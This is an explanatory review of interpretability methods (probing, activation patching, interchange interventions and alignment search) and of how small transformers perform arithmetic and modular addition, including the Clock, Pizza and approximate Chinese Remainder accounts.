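| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

Three 10-layer transformers trained on numbers N up to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30 averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of N and B held out from training.

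The probe results fit the staged solution well. At the token for D, which comes after N and B in the prompt, the probes recovered $B^D$ at layer 0 with an R² of 1.00. R² was 0.96 for the quotient, rounded or not, at layer 2, and 0.94 for the final answer at layer 9 in an output position. Linear regression on the raw N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.25 for $B^D$, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer.

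Probes could already read much of this from the untrained networks, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the probe results. Training closed 98 per cent of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score for $B^D$ at layer 0, but at most 33 per cent for the quotient at the D token.

There are other reasons to distrust these scores. The probing data contained only ten bases, so there were a few dozen combinations of B and D, and shuffled cross-validation puts the same combinations in training and test folds. A probe with 384 inputs could have memorised them. The quotient also equals N when D is 0 and is usually far smaller otherwise. Over the full range of N and B, guessing N when D is 0 and 0 otherwise gives an R² of about 0.97 without any division. Regression on the raw inputs cannot express that rule, so the baseline it provides is too low.

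### Blocking and swapping what the output reads

Darade and Thorat then stopped the output positions from attending to the D token at selected layers, leaving everything else in place.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83 |
| 0 | 99.83 |
| 0–1 | 73.08 |
| 0–2 | 55.85 |
| 4–9 | 99.75 |
| 2–9 | 91.04 |
| 1–9 | 35.06 |
| All | 32.06 |

The output depends mostly on information it receives at layer 1, before the point where probes decode the quotient best. But probes can already decode the quotient fairly well by layer 1, so blocking alone could not show what information the output was using.

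To test whether the output relies on the quotient at the D token, the researchers replaced what the output positions read there with what they would have read on a different "donor" problem. For example, when N=255, B=16 and D=1, the answer is 15. A donor with N=100 has a quotient of 6.25 and an answer of 6. If the output does rely on that quotient, the swap should push the answer towards 6.

When the donor differed only in N or only in B, none of the answers changed. When it differed only in D, 99.84 per cent of answers switched to the donor's. In the example, a donor with D=2 should turn 15 into 0. Swapping at layer 1 alone changed 67.63 per cent of answers, so the information about D travels through more than one layer.

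They also searched backwards from the output for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. Networks restricted to these connections, 28 per cent of those possible between positions, kept 93.40 per cent accuracy. N, B and D travelled along mostly separate paths and came together only at the output. Of the 18 connections found in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

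Darade and Thorat suggest that related quantities might appear at the D token anyway because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Operations needed at the output positions may therefore also run at positions where their results are not used.

### How far the finding goes

The swaps tested only the route from the D token to the output, and they showed that the output does not take the quotient from there. The output positions might still compute $B^D$ and the quotient themselves after receiving N, B and D, but Darade and Thorat did not determine what happens at that stage.

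The circuit search found connections that are enough to produce most answers, but it did not rule out other sets that would also be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components each copy the same input bit, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with either component alone reproduces every answer, even though the full system uses both. The restricted networks also lost about six percentage points of accuracy, so some of the omitted connections help produce correct answers.

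Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap in two-layer transformers that match nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but on harder versions of the task, removing that information from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. Further interventions suggested that depth still helps determine which positions the attention head attends to. A network may therefore use a value even when removing it doesn't affect accuracy.

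### What a probing result supports

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe beats guessing | The activations carry information related to the value |
| It also beats the raw inputs and untrained copies, on held-out expressions | Training made the value easier to read at that position and layer |
| Later values become readable at deeper layers | A sequential circuit is plausible |
| A linear probe fails at every position and layer | The network probably does not hold the value in linear form |
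| Swapping the value changes the answer as the algorithm predicts | The network uses the value on the route tested |

A failed probe is better evidence that a network doesn't compute a value when the same method finds a rival algorithm's values, as it did for a² and -b². For the chain task, a probe that finds 18 at the end of b=3-a shows that b is readable there. To conclude that the network computes c from b, the researcher also has to replace the 18 with, say, 10 and see the answer change from 22 to 14.

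## Testing which values are used with activation patching

To replace the 18 in b=3-a with a 10, a researcher needs an activation that represents 10 at that point in the network. The simplest way to get one is to run the network on a problem where b is 10, such as a=9+7, b=3-a, c=4+b. Here a is 16, b is 10 and the answer is 14.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. The clean run uses the original problem, and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run uses the altered problem. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with the saved version. Here the clean answer is 22 and the corrupted answer is 14. If patching the residual stream at the end of the second equation changes the answer from 14 back to 22, the difference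 between the two problems reaches the answer through that point. Repeating this for every position and layer shows which ones carry the difference.

The two exact methods predict different patching maps. A step-by-step network gets c from the value at the second equation, so patching that position after the layer that computes b should restore 22. In the four-layer signed sum, the last position directly adds a signed number from each equation. The second equation contributes -3 in both problems, so patching it should leave the answer at 14 in every layer. Patching the first equation just before the numbers are added should restore 22.

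### Scoring a partial effect

Many patches move the network only part of the way towards the clean answer. Before it answers, the network gives each candidate number a score called a logit. Write $\ell(r)$ for the logit of the clean answer $r$, $\ell(r')$ for that of the corrupted answer $r'$, and $D = \ell(r) - \ell(r')$ for the gap between them. Two common measures of a patch are

$$E_{\text{logit}} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}(r) - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}(r)}{\ell_{\text{clean}}(r) - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}(r)} \qquad E_{\text{diff}} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

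The first is the normalised change in the correct answer's logit, and the second is the normalised logit difference. On both, 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. Suppose the logits of 22 and 14 are 10 and 2 in the clean run, and 2 and 10 in the corrupted run:

| Effect of the patch | Logit of 22 | Logit of 14 | $E_{\text{logit}}$ | $E_{\text{diff}}$ |
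|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the clean logits | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Raises every logit by 4 | 6 | 14 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sets every logit to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row the network favours 14 as strongly as before, so the first measure shows an effect that isn't there. In the third row the patch has wiped out the prediction, but the logit difference shows half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this second error, which arises because a corrupted run usually favours one wrong answer and any general damage lowers that answer's logit. They still trust logit difference most when measures disagree, but recommend checking the individual logits too. In arithmetic it also helps to record which number the network gives, because neither formula would show that a patch had made it answer 5. Both ratios become unstable when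 the clean and corrupted runs score almost the same, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Probability can also miss components that lower the right answer's score. Zhang and Nanda studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Two attention heads in this model are known to lower the right name's score. In the corrupted runs the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the two heads when they measured probability, but found both when they measured logit difference. Accuracy doesn't show contributions too small to change the answer, although it suits a final check of a complete hypothesis.

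### Choosing the prompts, the direction and the site

A patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts. In the chain task, changing the 6 traces a and everything computed from it. Changing the 3 traces b without affecting a. Changing 3-a to 3+a traces the operation. The choice of what to change can determine which components a researcher finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in their sentences, they found at most one of the three heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

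Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing a word with adding random noise to its vector. On normal sentences, the copying heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, while replacement kept the usual pattern but switched the names' roles. Restoring a group of earlier heads brought back the full logit difference under replacement, but only about half of it under noise. They recommend replacement for this reason, and it is easy in arithmetic because one number can be swapped for another.

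The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for putting clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. "Noising" is putting corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the clean ones are necessary. If the corrupted problem changes both b and the 4 in c=4+b, restoring b alone will not bring back the answer, but corrupting b alone will break it. If instead only b changes and the network keeps two copies of it, either of which is enough, restoring one copy brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing. Denoising also gives little information about the role of a site late in the network, because a late activation already contains the results of all the clean computation before it.

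Patching the residual stream replaces everything the network has stored at one position up to that layer, while patching a single head replaces only what that head adds. Path patching is narrower still. It lets the change reach only one chosen later component, so it can show whether two components are directly connected. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then narrowing down.

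Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once. In a larger GPT-2 recalling facts, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of three to ten MLP layers had peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do a calculation together, or patching them all may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. The result measures the effect of the whole window rather than of any one layer, so Zhang and Nanda suggest trying single layers first.

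Researchers can also block attention between two positions, as Darade and Thorat did, but they have to swap activations to find out what information the network uses from that connection.

### Predicting an answer that neither prompt has

An interchange intervention is a stricter test than restoring a known answer, because the hypothesis usually has to predict a number that neither prompt would produce. Take a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The base problem, which receives the patch, is (2, 3, 4) with a sum of 9. The source problem, which supplies it, is (5, 2, 9) with a sum of 16. The predicted answer depends on what the patched site holds:

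| Content of the site | Calculation after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 2+3+4 | 9 |
| x | 5+3+4 | 12 |
| y | 2+2+4 | 8 |
| z | 2+3+9 | 14 |
| x+y | (5+2)+4 | 11 |
| y+z | 2+(2+9) | 13 |
| x+z | (5+9)+3 | 17 |
| x+y+z | 5+2+9 | 16 |

All eight answers differ, so a single swap can rule out seven of these hypotheses. This depends on the inputs chosen. From base to source, x rises by 3, y falls by 1 and z rises by 5, and each prediction is 9 plus the changes in the variables the site holds. If the source were (3, 2, 9) instead, x would rise by 1 and y would fall by 1, so a site that holds x+y would give 9, the same as an irrelevant site. A site that holds only z would give 14, the same as one that holds the whole sum. In modular arithmetic, the predictions have to differ after taking remainders.

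In random pairs, the base and source inputs often share a value, which can make two hypotheses predict the same result. If the numbers run from 1 to 10, y is the same in base and source for one pair in ten, and on those pairs patching a site that holds only x has the same effect as patching one that holds x+y. Researchers who report the share of successful swaps should also calculate the share each rival hypothesis predicts for the same pairs.

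An answer of 11 is also ambiguous, because the site may hold the sum 7, or it may hold 5 and 2 separately for a later layer to add. Swapping both numbers has the same effect as swapping their sum. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to look for a part of the site where patching changes x without changing y.

### From one swap to an algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this kind of test into a general method, using a sum of three numbers as their first illustration. The researcher writes down an algorithm, assigns each of its intermediate values V to a site L in the network, and checks whether

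$$N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base $b$ and source $s$. The left side is the network's answer to the base after the swap at L. The right side is the algorithm's answer to the base when V takes its value from the source. If the two sides agree for every pair and every intermediate value, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it correctly describes how the network's internal values affect one another and the answer. Real networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report the proportion of swaps that agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

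In their main experiment, two networks judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. A network based on BERT scored 88.5 per cent on the test set, and a recurrent network scored 46.3 per cent. For each intermediate value in a logical algorithm for the task, the researchers made a million swaps among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer the algorithm predicted. At least one swap in the group had to be predicted to change the answer, because swaps at a site with no effect would match every prediction of no change. The groups were much larger for the BERT-based network than for the recurrent one. Probes could recover one of the intermediate values at nearly every site tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

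These swaps replaced whole vectors. A network may instead spread a value over many neurons that also carry other values, so that no group of neurons holds it alone. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, deal with this by training a rotation of the activation vector and swapping only some of the rotated coordinates. If the rows of a matrix $R$ are the $k$ chosen directions, the patched vector is

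$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top} R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only $R$, so that the swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

They tested it on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. In the first layer, the learned directions reached an accuracy of 1.00, while the best groups of neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60. By the third layer, the learned directions had fallen to about 0.50, no better than chance. These scores are on the training examples, so by themselves they don't show that the alignment holds for new ones.

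The researchers also checked whether the network stored the result of a comparison or only the objects being compared. The same ambiguity arises in addition, where a network might store the sum 7 or the separate numbers 5 and 2. The researchers searched the learned directions for a part that held the first object and found none, with an accuracy of about 0.51. In a second experiment, on BERT, a site that seemed to hold the relation between two words split almost perfectly into the two words themselves, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. Without this check, they would have wrongly concluded from a perfect score that BERT computed the relation at that site.

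### A GPT-2 that adds three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied these methods to the sum of three numbers, x, y and z. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it gave the right sum for all 1,000 combinations of numbers from 1 to 10. They then searched each of the model's 12 layers for directions that behaved like x, y, z, x+y, y+z, x+z or the whole sum. Each search could use up to 256 directions in the residual stream, taken across all the token positions together.

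Up to layer 4, patching could swap x, y and z separately with high accuracy, as expected given that each number enters the network at its own token. By layer 11, only swapping the whole sum still worked. In between, the accuracies changed gradually, and no partial sum fitted perfectly. Of the three partial sums, x+y fitted best, probably because the position of y can attend to x but not to z. These results are consistent with a network that tends to add from left to right, but not with one that finishes x+y at a definite layer before it starts adding z. The patched directions covered every position, so the results don't show where in the prompt the network forms the sum.

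The whole sum scored perfectly in every layer, even before the network had added any numbers. Swapping all the information about x, y and z always carries over the source's answer, however that information is represented. Pîslar and colleagues therefore treat the whole-sum hypothesis, which describes no intermediate step, as trivial.

An accuracy of, say, 70 per cent is hard to interpret. The hypothesis might be right for most inputs, or it might misdescribe the network everywhere and often predict the right answer anyway. Pîslar and colleagues look for the inputs on which each hypothesis works, and combine several hypotheses into one description. For example, a network might add x and y first when x is small, and y and z first when x is larger. The combined description has two scores. Faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy, and strength is the share of inputs that it explains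 with a non-trivial hypothesis:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial hypothesis}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Raising strength tends to lower faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial hypothesis gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to x+y gives full strength but more failed swaps. The researchers set a minimum faithfulness of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, then repeatedly chose the hypothesis that could cover the most remaining inputs and assigned those inputs to it. At layer 7, combined descriptions explained more inputs than single hypotheses when the minimum was 0.9 or higher, but not when it was 0.8.

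A logic task with only 64 inputs gave similar results. When no failed swaps were allowed, single hypotheses explained at most about half of the inputs, while one combination explained 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. But the method picks its groups of inputs using the same swaps it then scores, so some of the gain may come from the freedom to choose the groups. The case that the network uses two procedures would be stronger if the groups followed a simple rule, such as small x against large x, and that rule also held in a second trained network.

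### Backup components and unfamiliar states

The network may normally use a site even if swapping its activation changes nothing. Some language models have backup heads that become active when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible. An effect of that size is usually noticeable, but it makes an important component look minor. Denoising helps, as does patching the suspected backups together with the main component.

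The opposite error is also possible, because a patch can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Interchange interventions do this by design. After the swap at the start of this section, the first equation still gives a as 16 while the second holds 18, although 3-16 is 10. These activations occur separately in normal use, but never together. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Grant and colleagues, who found that such departures are common in ordinary patching and in learned alignments, and analysed when they are harmless. The paper also cites evidence that interaction effects distort patching estimates more when the clean and patched activations differ more. This favours source problems that differ from the base in only one or two numbers.

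*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, includes an automatic check. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of a component's normal activations and measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

The library flags activations with D above 2, and treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. A threshold of 2 is too low for large vectors, because normal activations in a vector of 768 numbers typically have a D of around 28, the square root of 768. Setting the threshold from normal runs not used to estimate μ and Σ is safer. The check also covers only one component at a time, so it can miss an unusual combination of individually normal activations.

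### The dispute over subspaces

Swapping only some directions of an activation creates another problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 0 for the base prompt and 4 for the source prompt, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but raising it would change the answer. Swapping the whole activation gives (4, 0), which has no effect. Swapping only along the diagonal gives (2, 2), which changes the answer by raising the second coordinate to a value it has on neither prompt. The diagonal therefore appears to store the value, although the network doesn't normally use that direction.

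Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. Distributed alignment search picked out a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. The inside of an MLP is especially prone to the illusion because it has many more dimensions than the MLP's output, so many directions inside it don't affect that output. The residual stream is less prone, and there the researchers found a direction for the same information that held up in further tests. One warning sign, as in the example with two coordinates, is that the partial swap changes the answer but swapping the whole activation does not.

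In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed how common the illusion is in practice. They also argued, according to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, that an alignment is useful if it lets a researcher predict and control the model. That is a good defence for steering a model, but it doesn't help much with finding out how a network adds, because a swap can control the answer through a route that the network never uses by itself. Makelov and colleagues consider another reading, in which the layer holds the value twice and the two copies cancel out. They find it implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair.

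### Alignments and circuits that fit too easily

Learned alignments become less informative as they become more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can produce every possible output. A flexible enough alignment can then carry out the algorithm itself. It can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer.

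In practice, flexible alignments reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. But their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the alignment's training data. Linear alignments followed the model's ability more closely during training, although they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the search to linear alignments when there is reason to think the network stores the value linearly. That would exclude b in a signed-sum network, where a flexible alignment could compute b but a linear one could not. The controls used for probes (held-out numbers and untrained copies of the network) make sense for alignments too. When Geiger and colleagues ran such a check on random networks in their 2023 study, the search failed on small networks but began to succeed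 when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

Several different explanations of a network can pass even strict tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Two different algorithms also passed interchange intervention tests perfectly, at a total of 159 combinations of sites. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer.

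XOR is an extreme case because it has only four noise-free inputs and every value is 0 or 1, so a wrong algorithm can easily agree by chance. A chain task modulo 23 allows many more swaps and produces far fewer coincidences. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, so a more complex task does not guarantee a single answer. They suggest judging an explanation by several kinds of evidence, and by whether the parts it leaves out have no effect. On the chain task, this means using the same swaps to test the signed sum, half-learned rules and the step-by-step method, and reporting which failed.

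## How a transformer adds two numbers

A network has to add whether it works through a chain task step by step or merges the steps. Small networks trained to add modulo a prime number usually represent each number as a set of angles. Researchers have analyzed this one-step addition many times but still disagree about parts of how it works.

### Numbers as points on circles

Let p be the modulus and k a whole number, called the frequency. The network represents a number a by two coordinates:

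$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right)$$

The cosine and sine of 2πkn/p place each number n at a point on a circle, where p is the modulus and k is the frequency. With p = 23 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 15.65 degrees apart. With k = 5, they are five times as far apart, and the numbers closest to 0 on the circle are 9 and 14.

Adding two numbers modulo 23 corresponds to adding their angles, because numbers that differ by 23 have the same angle. Suppose the network has to compute c=9+b when b is 18. At k=1, 18 has an angle of 281.7 degrees and 9 has an angle of 140.9 degrees. The total is 422.6 degrees, a full turn plus 62.6 degrees, which is the angle of 4. This is the correct answer, since 27 is 4 modulo 23. Subtracting a number corresponds to rotating by its angle in the opposite direction.

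To pick an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score that adds up the evidence from several circles:

$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Each term is 1 if the candidate's angle matches the angle of the sum, and falls as the two move apart. For 18+9 with the frequencies 1, 5 and 8, some of the scores are as follows (the totals come from unrounded values):

| Candidate | k=1 | k=5 | k=8 | Total |
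|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **3.00** |
| 3 or 5 | 0.96 | 0.20 | -0.58 | 0.59 |
| 13 or 18 | -0.78 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.68 | -0.58 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| 9 or 22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | -0.07 | 0.99 |
| 11 or 20 | -0.33 | -0.99 | -0.92 | -2.24 |

Because 23 is prime, only the right answer, 4, scores exactly 1 on any circle. With just one circle, a small error could still change the model's answer, since 3 and 5 score 0.96 at k=1. But each frequency puts different numbers next to 4, and no wrong answer is close to 4 on all three circles. The highest total for a wrong answer is 1.07, compared with 3 for the right one. With all 11 distinct frequencies, the right answer would score 11 and every wrong answer exactly -0.5.

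### The first full analysis

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this method in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, and described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Each prompt had three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the network gave its answer at the equals sign. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

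The researchers first looked for waves in the weights. The embedding, which assigns a vector to each input number, had appreciable waves at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of those. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits lay almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the sine and cosine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted version of the score above explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

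They then tested this account by ablation, which means deleting part of a network's activity and measuring the effect. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, the error that training minimises, by a large factor. Deleting everything except those five frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

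These ablations show which waves the network needs, but they leave a gap in the explanation. Adding angles requires products, because

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

and the neurons in this MLP only apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the analysis never explained how such neurons produce the required terms. Its own explanation treats the MLP as carrying out a numerical integration.

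### From memorising to computing

The network first memorized its training pairs. It soon got all of them right but did badly on unseen pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed jump is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring the loss throughout training, first keeping only the five frequencies and then removing only those five. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, even for pairs it had already memorised, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Over the next 4,600 epochs, weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised solution. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only during this last stage.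 The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay.

A network can contain most of a general method before its test accuracy rises. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found an extreme case in MLPs trained on sums modulo 97 with 30 per cent of the training labels corrupted. These networks got 0.40 per cent of unseen pairs right, which is below chance. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and phase (the angle at which its wave starts) and replaced the weights with ideal waves at those settings, which raised accuracy to 95.8 per cent. The networks had already learned how the frequencies and phases should fit together, but they lacked the clean waves needed for a working algorithm.

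### Clock and Pizza

Attention can supply the products needed to add angles, because a head multiplies what it copies by a weight that also depends on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, and the other used constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings together. Both learned the task perfectly.

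According to Zhong and colleagues, the network with ordinary attention added angles, which they call the Clock algorithm. The network with constant attention used a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points. The midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\left(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}\right)$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, except that it points the opposite way when the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two thin slices, hence the name. The network then uses absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily, to remove the ambiguity and double the angle. This works because |cos t| - |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting logit is

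$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The Clock logit has the same formula but lacks the first factor. That factor is near zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. For 18+9, it is 0.33 at k=1, 0.99 at k=5 and 0.92 at k=8. Including the factor lowers the right answer's total from 3.00 to 2.24, and the best wrong candidates become 13 and 18, each with a total of 1.32. The network still gets the sum right because the other two circles compensate for the weak one.

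Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a-b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread over all pairs. It is low for Pizza because the difference largely determines the logit. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect a logit. It is high for Pizza, which adds the two embeddings before doing anything else. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed at particular values of a-b, as the Pizza formula predicts.

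Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found that the algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Wider networks needed more attention to switch. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings circular enough to include in this comparison. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks' algorithms for later study.

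### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. A prime such as 23 can't be split up like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours. For 18+9, the nearest candidates are 3, 4 and 5 at k=1; 13, 4 and 18 at k=5; and 1, 4 and 7 at k=8, so 4 is the only number in every group.

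The researchers prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. Networks with trained embeddings or more than one hidden layer learned roughly that many frequencies. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learned every frequency, and the researchers don't know why the two cases differ.

In all the architectures tested, the input to a typical first-layer neuron was close to one wave in a plus one wave in b. Nanda and colleagues had instead fitted products of waves, but to the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates products, which helps reconcile the two findings.

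The unified description covers almost any network that combines evidence from several circles, but it does not specify how a network finds the angle of the sum on each circle, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined this step in 703 trained networks of each of four architectures. If each neuron's waves in a and b have the same phase, the neurons at that frequency together encode only the sum of the two points, which is what Pizza uses. If the phases differ, the neurons encode both points separately. Transformers with ordinary attention mostly had matching phases, and so did a published network that Zhong and colleagues had classed as Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

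Their data support the weaker claim that the first MLP layers of the two kinds of transformer are much more alike than the original account suggested. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also carried a wave in the summed angle, which attention must have helped to produce. The two kinds still differed strongly as groups in gradient symmetricity, but neither of the 2023 measures was always enough to tell which kind an individual network was.

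The measures can also mislead about the mechanism. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs without attention on sums modulo 31. Those that grokked had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, well inside the Clock range, even though a lack of attention was supposed to favour Pizza. This is probably because these MLPs receive a and b separately instead of already summed. In the study of 703 networks, MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side also scored high. A high score therefore shows that the answer's strength does not depend on a-b, but it is weak evidence of which component did the multiplying.

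Fitting a formula to the logits can also mislead. Sager and colleagues built artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that Clock waves explained 81 per cent of the variance. Pizza waves explained just as much of the variance in artificial Clock logits. A researcher therefore has to check whether adding the second set of waves improves the fit, which it hardly did for the MLPs.

### What is now settled

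For networks with one hidden layer, the explanation is nearly complete. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one with 512 neurons on sums modulo 23, the modulus of the chain tasks. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. A single neuron's output mixes the right signal with noise that depends on its phase, but the phases are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the outputs are added. He, Wang and colleagues also prove that in a slightly idealised network, which squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, the logits have a peak at a+b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 18+9, the smaller peaks are at 13 and 18, the same wrong answers that score high under the Pizza formula.

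It is less clear why training produces waves. He and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner tends to start out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the weights as waves from the start, and tries to derive the waves from the training data instead. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself need not settle on one frequency, so the task alone does not guarantee the clean pattern found in wide networks.

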